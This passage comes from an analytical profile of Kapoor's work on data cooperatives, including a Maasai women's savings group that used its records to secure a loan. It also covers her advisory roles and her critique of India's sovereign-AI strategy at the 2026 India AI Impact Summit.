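The idea went further in Loviluku, a Maasai village near Arusha in northern Tanzania. The founder of a women's savings group there tells the group's story in platform.coop's *Enyorata Loviluku*. From 2019 the women each put in $0.50 to $3 a week and lent the money to one another at 1 per cent interest. The group grew from 15 women to 50 in three years, and some wanted larger loans than it could provide. Banks considered them risky, and few of the women had land to offer as security.

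They did have an exercise book recording three years of contributions, loans and repayments. The group moved these records into a mobile app with support from Aapti and Data2X, and money from the Rockefeller Foundation and Dalberg Catalyst. Trainers held workshops in Swahili and Maasai on the women's rights to their data and how to use it to get credit. The group then took its combined records to a local bank, Mwanga Hakika, which approved its first loan without collateral.

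The bank had not yet paid out the loan when the founder wrote, and the group expected the money early the following year. Nicole and colleagues cited the founder's account in July 2025, so the group must have expected the loan by early 2026 at the latest. Neither they nor Project Liberty Institute confirms that it arrived.

The app and the loan approval are still more than the Megha project has produced, but it is hard to tell how much the data cooperative contributed to the approval. The women had saved and repaid reliably for years, and the bank might have approved the loan on the basis of the exercise book alone. The involvement of international organisations may also have reassured it. Offering banks paper records from some savings groups and digital records from others would help separate these explanations.

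### Spreading the model

The 17 Rooms group also planned a handbook and a support lab that would give cooperatives individual help. Data2X produced the handbook, *How To Build a Data Cooperative*, with Aapti and Open Data Manchester and published it in June 2024. It takes a group through four steps: deciding whether a data cooperative suits it, identifying what members would gain, designing the governance and building the infrastructure. Later descriptions of the work by Data2X and Project Liberty Institute mention the handbook but not the lab.

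Kapoor and 14 co-authors also wrote *Equitable Digital Transformation* (Bühler, Calzada and colleagues, 2023), a policy brief for the G20 group of large economies. They recommend data cooperatives to small firms and communities that can't compete with large technology companies, and ask governments for supportive laws, funding, training, shared digital platforms, international cooperation and proper evaluation.

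The brief's recommendations go further than its evidence supports. It defines a data cooperative as a member-owned organisation that manages data democratically, but several of its ten cases don't fit that definition. M-Pesa and Nubank are commercial services, which the brief presents as examples of what digital platforms can do. It labels Farmerline a "data coop" but describes it as a Ghanaian technology company and doesn't mention member ownership. It also cites estimates that sharing data could add up to 4 per cent to GDP, but these are for data sharing in general, so they don't show what cooperatives would add.

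The newest project is in South East Asia. In March 2026 Project Liberty Institute, an American non-profit, announced that it and Aapti aimed to hold three roundtables, in Bangkok, Manila and Jakarta, to discuss which data the participants' communities could manage and what a cooperative would need. Kapoor said that emerging economies must ensure that digital change does not "reduce citizens to users". The two organisations planned to build a network of people interested in trying the model, which may lead to cooperatives, but they did not commit to creating any.

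### Money, skills and legal rights

Most of the practitioners in the 2021 survey depended on grants, public money or private investment, and only a quarter described any earned income. Driver's Seat's only income at the time came from selling data and insights to public authorities. By 2025 it had moved to a research project at Princeton University, according to Nicole and colleagues. In *Participatory and inclusive data stewardship*, Field Reid and Modhvadia (2024) reported that funding and capacity were still barriers, and that such schemes had been evaluated too little to tell whether they deliver what they promise.

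Kapoor's best reply is to work with existing cooperatives, which already have staff, meetings and a source of income. Income from the data then has to cover only the extra work the data creates. The argument is reasonable, but Enyorata Loviluku still needed outside money for its app, and its founder doesn't say what the app costs to run.

Existing organisations can also help members who have little experience with technology. Aapti staff describe a farming platform in Kerala that worked through a cooperative bank with over 1,000 registered farmers, while a state agency provided training in data collection. The bank and local self-help groups kept control of the data. But IT for Change's findings suggest that training alone is not enough. Someone has to enter the data, and a cooperative that relies on frontline workers for this should pay them for their time.

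Even a small group's data can be valuable. Fifty women's savings records would interest few advertisers, but they can matter a great deal to a bank deciding whether to lend to those women. Groups that need larger datasets can combine their data, as American credit unions are doing through a shared data exchange. However, if a few members fall behind on repayments, the combined record could make it harder for the others to get credit.

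The legal difficulties are greatest for data trusts, which derive from English trust law. Lawyers who advised the Open Data Institute's early pilots thought trust law unsuitable because data can't be held in trust. Ben McFarlane, a law professor at Oxford, replied that people's legal rights over data can be held in trust. Cooperatives can avoid this dispute by registering under existing law, as MIDATA did in Switzerland and Driver's Seat did in Colorado.

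Registration gives members a way to govern the data they have, but no right to data that others hold. The women in Loviluku wrote their own records, and Driver's Seat collected data through its members' phones, so neither had to ask a company for it. Drivers who want to know how an app allocates jobs would need a legal right to that information, as would residents of a Bengaluru neighbourhood who object to what a company has mapped there. A cooperative could help them use such a right only once the right exists.

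## Advisory roles and positions on digital infrastructure and AI

Kapoor has sat on several bodies that advise governments or try to influence them. None of these bodies can make law, and only a government can give people a legal right to data that others hold.

| Body | What it does | Kapoor's role | Dates | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Governance Futures | Brings together young professionals to discuss future global problems | Fellow | 2018–19 | MyData |
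| World Economic Forum's Global Future Council on data equity | Publishes definitions and guidance | Member | 2023–24 | Tech Policy Press |
| Think20, India | Sends think tanks' proposals to the G20 | Member, task force on digital public infrastructure | India's G20 presidency (2023) | Tech Policy Press |
| Think20, Brazil | As above | Member or co-chair | Brazil's G20 presidency (2024) | Tech Policy Press, Asian Development Bank |
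| Ostrom Workshop, Indiana University | Studies how groups govern shared resources | Visiting fellow | Not given | Brookings |
| Data Trusts Initiative, Cambridge University | Supports research on data trusts | Advisory board | Not given | Brookings |
| India Urban Data Exchange | Runs a platform for sharing city data | Advisory board | Not given | Brookings |
| Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data | Promotes the use of data for development goals | Board member | Current in the latest profile | Tech Policy Press |

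Think20 is an official G20 engagement group, but ThePrint describes it as an "idea bank", and governments can ignore its ideas. The advisory boards can only advise their own projects. The Global Partnership's board presumably has some authority over the partnership, but not over the governments that work with it. The Platform Cooperativism Consortium says Kapoor regularly advises policymakers, but doesn't name any.

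Tech Policy Press describes only Kapoor's Global Partnership post as current. Its profile of her is undated but probably later than the Asian Development Bank's 2024 profile, since it lists 15 years of experience instead of 14. It lists her World Economic Forum and Think20 posts as past, and apparently her Ostrom fellowship too. The Ostrom Workshop lists her as a collaborator without a title or dates. Tech Policy Press doesn't mention the two advisory boards, so she may have left them.

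The profiles also differ on Kapoor's role in Brazil. The Asian Development Bank biography calls her a co-chair of the task force on "platformisation of government services", while Tech Policy Press calls her a member of a task force on digital public infrastructure. Platformisation was one topic within Task Force 5, and T20 Brasil's *TF05 Inclusive digital transformation* lists Kapoor under that topic with Caroline Khene and Carolina Rossini. T20 and C20 (2024) name Data Privacy Brasil and the Observer Research Foundation as the task force's "lead co-chairs". That title implies that there were other co-chairs, so Kapoor was probably one of several, with responsibility for a single topic. According to T20 Brasil's *Communiqué* (2024), the organising committee consulted the lead co-chairs on the final recommendations, so she may have had little say in those.

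### The data equity council

The World Economic Forum's council had about 20 members, including employees of Google, Palantir and Mastercard, government officials from Rwanda and Saudi Arabia, and digital rights campaigners. It published three documents while Kapoor was a member.

The first, the World Economic Forum's *Data Equity* (2023), is about the data behind generative AI. It distinguishes four kinds of fairness: whether a dataset represents marginalised groups, whether it records attributes such as race and income that help reveal bias, who can use the data and tools, and whether the results are fair. The council acknowledged that these aims can conflict with privacy, because including more people in a dataset may mean watching them more closely. It also argued that people who contribute to an AI system should share in its profits, which it called "data value equity" in the Forum's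 *Defining Data Equity* (2024).

The last document, the World Economic Forum's *Advancing Data Equity* (2024), turns the definition into questions for organisations to ask themselves, such as whether they need to collect the data and whether the people it describes can see it. One of its six case studies is about Indigenous territories missing from digital maps. The council suggests letting communities check the maps and control whether sensitive places appear on them, which would address both worries about maps that Kapoor raised in 2022.

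However, none of the three documents credits her with a particular part. The influence of another member, Maui Hudson, is easier to trace because the council based its framework on a Māori model and cites a paper by Hudson and others for it. The framework is voluntary, and a company could answer every question in it honestly and still keep all the profits.

### The government's case at the India AI Impact Summit

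In February 2026 India hosted the fourth in a series of international AI summits, the first in the Global South. On the podcast Computer Says Maybe before the summit, Kapoor expressed doubts about the whole series, asking, "Why are we doing this again?" But she had come to see some symbolic value in India hosting it, and she was pleased that civil society organisations would have space on three of the days.

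For the summit, Aapti worked with the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation critical of large technology companies, and The Maybe, which makes the podcast, on a series of interviews and essays about words they expected politicians and companies to misuse, such as "sovereignty". Aapti also co-organised a symposium on participatory AI and helped make a bingo card of summit jargon, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

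Indian officials used "sovereignty" to mean control over how AI systems are designed, deployed and governed. They argued that this control would help with healthcare, education and farming, and let citizens use services in their own languages (Lokmat Times, *Sovereign AI holds control, solutions for India’s real challenges, says policymakers*, 2026). Abhishek Singh, head of the government's IndiaAI Mission, said India was not competing to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any intellectual task a human can) (Sharma, *Not in AGI race, sovereignty is our aim*, 2026).

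Kapoor co-wrote the essay *The India AI Impact Summit 2026* with three others (Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues, 2026). It critically quotes the government's AI Governance Guidelines, under which regulators should support innovation while reducing "real harms", "avoid compliance-heavy regimes" and review their rules periodically. The essay also cites investments in India of US$17.5 billion by Microsoft and US$35 billion by Amazon.

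This is a sensible strategy for a country that can't match American spending on AI. Someone who needs medical information in Marathi benefits from a good answer whether or not an Indian company trained the model. Foreign money also provides computing capacity sooner than India could build it alone, and strict rules might delay services that people need. Gateway House's *India’s quest for sovereign AI* (2026) describes the aim as a hybrid of global innovation and local control. Kapoor objects that India is getting much more global innovation than local control.

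### Kapoor's reply

On the summit's first day, Prime Minister Narendra Modi presented an AI framework called MANAV, in which the N stands for national sovereignty. He summed up that part with a Hindi slogan meaning "your data, your right". In The Wire the following week, Kapoor welcomed the link between sovereignty and people's rights but argued that the summit had done little to give those rights substance.

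Kapoor wrote that most of the talk about "democratising" AI concerned who could use the models and in which languages, and that wider use "does not redistribute power or value". India's digital payments support her claim about power. The payment system UPI is an open protocol, yet Google Pay and Walmart-owned PhonePe dominate it, as Deshmukh and colleagues point out. But her claim about value goes too far, because people who send money through UPI gain something without owning any part of it, and a farmer could gain from a chatbot's advice in the same way.

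It is harder to know how many people gain. Kapoor said on the podcast that about 800 million Indians have a mobile phone, but that this doesn't show how many use one, or for what. On a panel that Aapti co-hosted at the summit on 20 February, she recalled that earlier campaigns to bring people into digital finance lost users once companies found they couldn't make money from the poorer majority (transcript in Digital Watch, *Global Perspectives on Openness and Trust in AI*, 2026). If AI companies behave the same way, a count of new users during the boom will exaggerate the lasting benefit.

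#### Dependence on American infrastructure

Kapoor argued that India had weakened its bargaining position by signing agreements on computing, data centres and data sharing, and she singled out Pax Silica, an American-led coalition. A speaker at Open Future's *Webinar on Digital Public Infrastructure* similarly criticised India's alignment with the coalition. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* reports that American officials also used the summit to promote a programme that would let other countries build "sovereign" AI on American chips, cloud services and models while keeping sensitive data at home.

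Storing data within a country protects it from some risks, but a supplier can still withdraw its service. *Inclusive Digital Public Infrastructure Expands Public Power and Value* (Schoemaker and De Souza, 2025) gives the example of the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor, who lost access to Microsoft services because of American sanctions. A government that runs its hospitals on a foreign company's AI model has reason to worry about losing access too.

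Still, Kapoor doesn't compare India's position with how it would be without the agreements. Turning down the investment would leave the country with less computing capacity, which would also put it in a weak bargaining position. Schoemaker and De Souza call pure sovereignty a "chimera" because even Russia relies heavily on foreign components, and they favour keeping control over key functions. By that standard, much depends on whether the contracts would let an Indian agency inspect a system or move to another supplier, but Kapoor's article doesn't discuss the terms of any specific agreement.

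Openly released models are a partial solution, since a developer can't take back a copy that someone has already downloaded. Anne Bouverot, France's special envoy for AI, told the panel that open source helps challengers catch up and lets countries build on each other's work. But Kapoor said treating openness as a way to spread adoption was "quite a dangerous frame" for the Global South, because its people could end up testing models built elsewhere. Her worry is reasonable, but it applies at least as much to closed models, which India can't modify or run independently.

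#### Rights holders instead of users

Kapoor wrote that a user merely accepts the terms of service, while a rights holder has entitlements and the standing to negotiate them. She wants communities that supply data in their languages to count as co-creators of the value that companies make from it. The possible tools she named were data cooperatives, the licences that the African language project Masakhane is considering, and a Mozilla scheme that lets contributors set terms for their data. In March 2026 she drew the same contrast between citizens and users when Aapti announced its roundtables in South East Asia.

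Karen Hao, a journalist on the panel, described a case where something like this worked. Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station in New Zealand, wanted software to transcribe its archive for people learning the language. The station asked the community whether they wanted the tool and explained what data it would need. Within days, people had consented to share enough recordings to train a speech recognition model. The station then asked the community what to build next.

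The Te Hiku station had its community's trust and a shared purpose. Hindi has hundreds of millions of speakers and no single organisation that could negotiate for them. For a language with few recordings, strict terms could discourage the only interested developer and leave its speakers without a model. Kapoor calls such frictions "necessary", but she doesn't say how a community should weigh that risk. The risk was smaller for Te Hiku because the station was building the tool itself.

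#### What governance leaves out

Kapoor's last complaint was that the summit treated governance mainly as a matter of technical risk and compliance, and neglected the concentration of computing power, data and markets. This seems a fair criticism of the summit, but it is less true of the Indian state as a whole. Ravneet Kaur, who chairs the Competition Commission of India and sat on the same panel as Kapoor, described the commission's October 2025 study of AI markets, which identified concentration, lock-in and exclusive partnerships as risks. The study may not change much by itself, because the commission's response to AI so far relies partly on companies auditing themselves, and Kaur said it steps in over intellectual property only when a company abuses its rights.

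The January essay makes a related criticism of earlier summits, whose commitments addressed "a narrow band of future-looking risks" from the most advanced AI and said less about labour, competition and children's safety. The essay objects to these priorities but doesn't estimate how likely or serious the future risks are. The series' March follow-up, *Beyond Impact Lingo* (Deshmukh and Samdub, 2026), attacks a "machine god" vision of AI, but Kapoor did not co-write it, so it isn't evidence of her own position.

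Kapoor proposed independent evaluations, public-interest audits and organised resistance to harmful systems in place of company self-regulation and oversight by the state alone. She had been less hopeful about resistance on the podcast, where she said that Indians had much less ability to negotiate from below and that she didn't expect American-style opposition to data centres in India within 12 to 18 months unless somebody organised it. Auditors would need access to the systems they examine, and a company can refuse unless a law or contract requires it to cooperate. Kapoor presents community scrutiny as especially important where governments are unable or unwilling to regulate, but in those places nobody is likely to make companies give auditors access.

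### Micro-sovereignty and the "big public"

In a conversation that Data2X published on 5 February, shortly before the summit, Kapoor described a "big public" of people who bargain collectively with platforms and institutions, as a counterweight to Big Tech and Big Government. They might gain what she calls micro-sovereignty, or community-level control over digital infrastructure and its rules.

Her two examples were the broadband networks that some communities in Brazil run themselves and Mastodon, a social network of separately run servers that can exchange posts. The people in charge of each Mastodon server set its rules and can block other servers. Both examples give small groups real choices, within limits. A local broadband network still needs a connection to the wider internet, usually through a larger company. A Mastodon server may have a single owner who consults nobody, so local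 control isn't necessarily democratic.

In an interview for the series Aapti co-produced, published by the AI Now Institute (2026), the researcher Rafael Grohmann describes a similar idea, a "popular digital sovereignty" that he has studied in Latin American social movements and cooperatives. *Governing Digital Public Infrastructure as a Commons* (Avila, Chandrasekhar et al., 2024) made a related proposal to the Brazilian task force on which Kapoor served.

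It is much harder to see how a community could control a large AI model. A village can afford a radio mast, but not the computing needed to train a leading model. It could run an openly released model on rented or shared machines and decide what to use it for, when to update it and who may see the questions people ask, but it would have no say in what the developer had trained the model to do.

Communities could also build smaller models of their own. Hao argued on the panel that many communities and industries should each develop the AI they need, instead of one company distributing a single model to everyone. That is realistic for transcribing Māori but less so for a general assistant. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute conceded on the podcast that much of what people love about chatbots comes from their scale. Hao's other example, the BigScience project, produced a large language model collectively,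 but it took over a thousand researchers from 250 institutions.

Sharing in the governance of a system may be more practical for a community when the system is too large for it to run. Schoemaker and De Souza describe a forum for Pix, the payment system owned by Brazil's central bank, where banks, payment companies and consumer organisations give feedback every quarter. India could set up a similar forum for publicly funded computing or language models, with seats for cooperatives and the communities that supply data. Its members would have less control than the owners of a village network, and the Brazilian forum only collects feedback. To give members bargaining power, the government would have to let them refuse the use of their data or attach conditions to public money.
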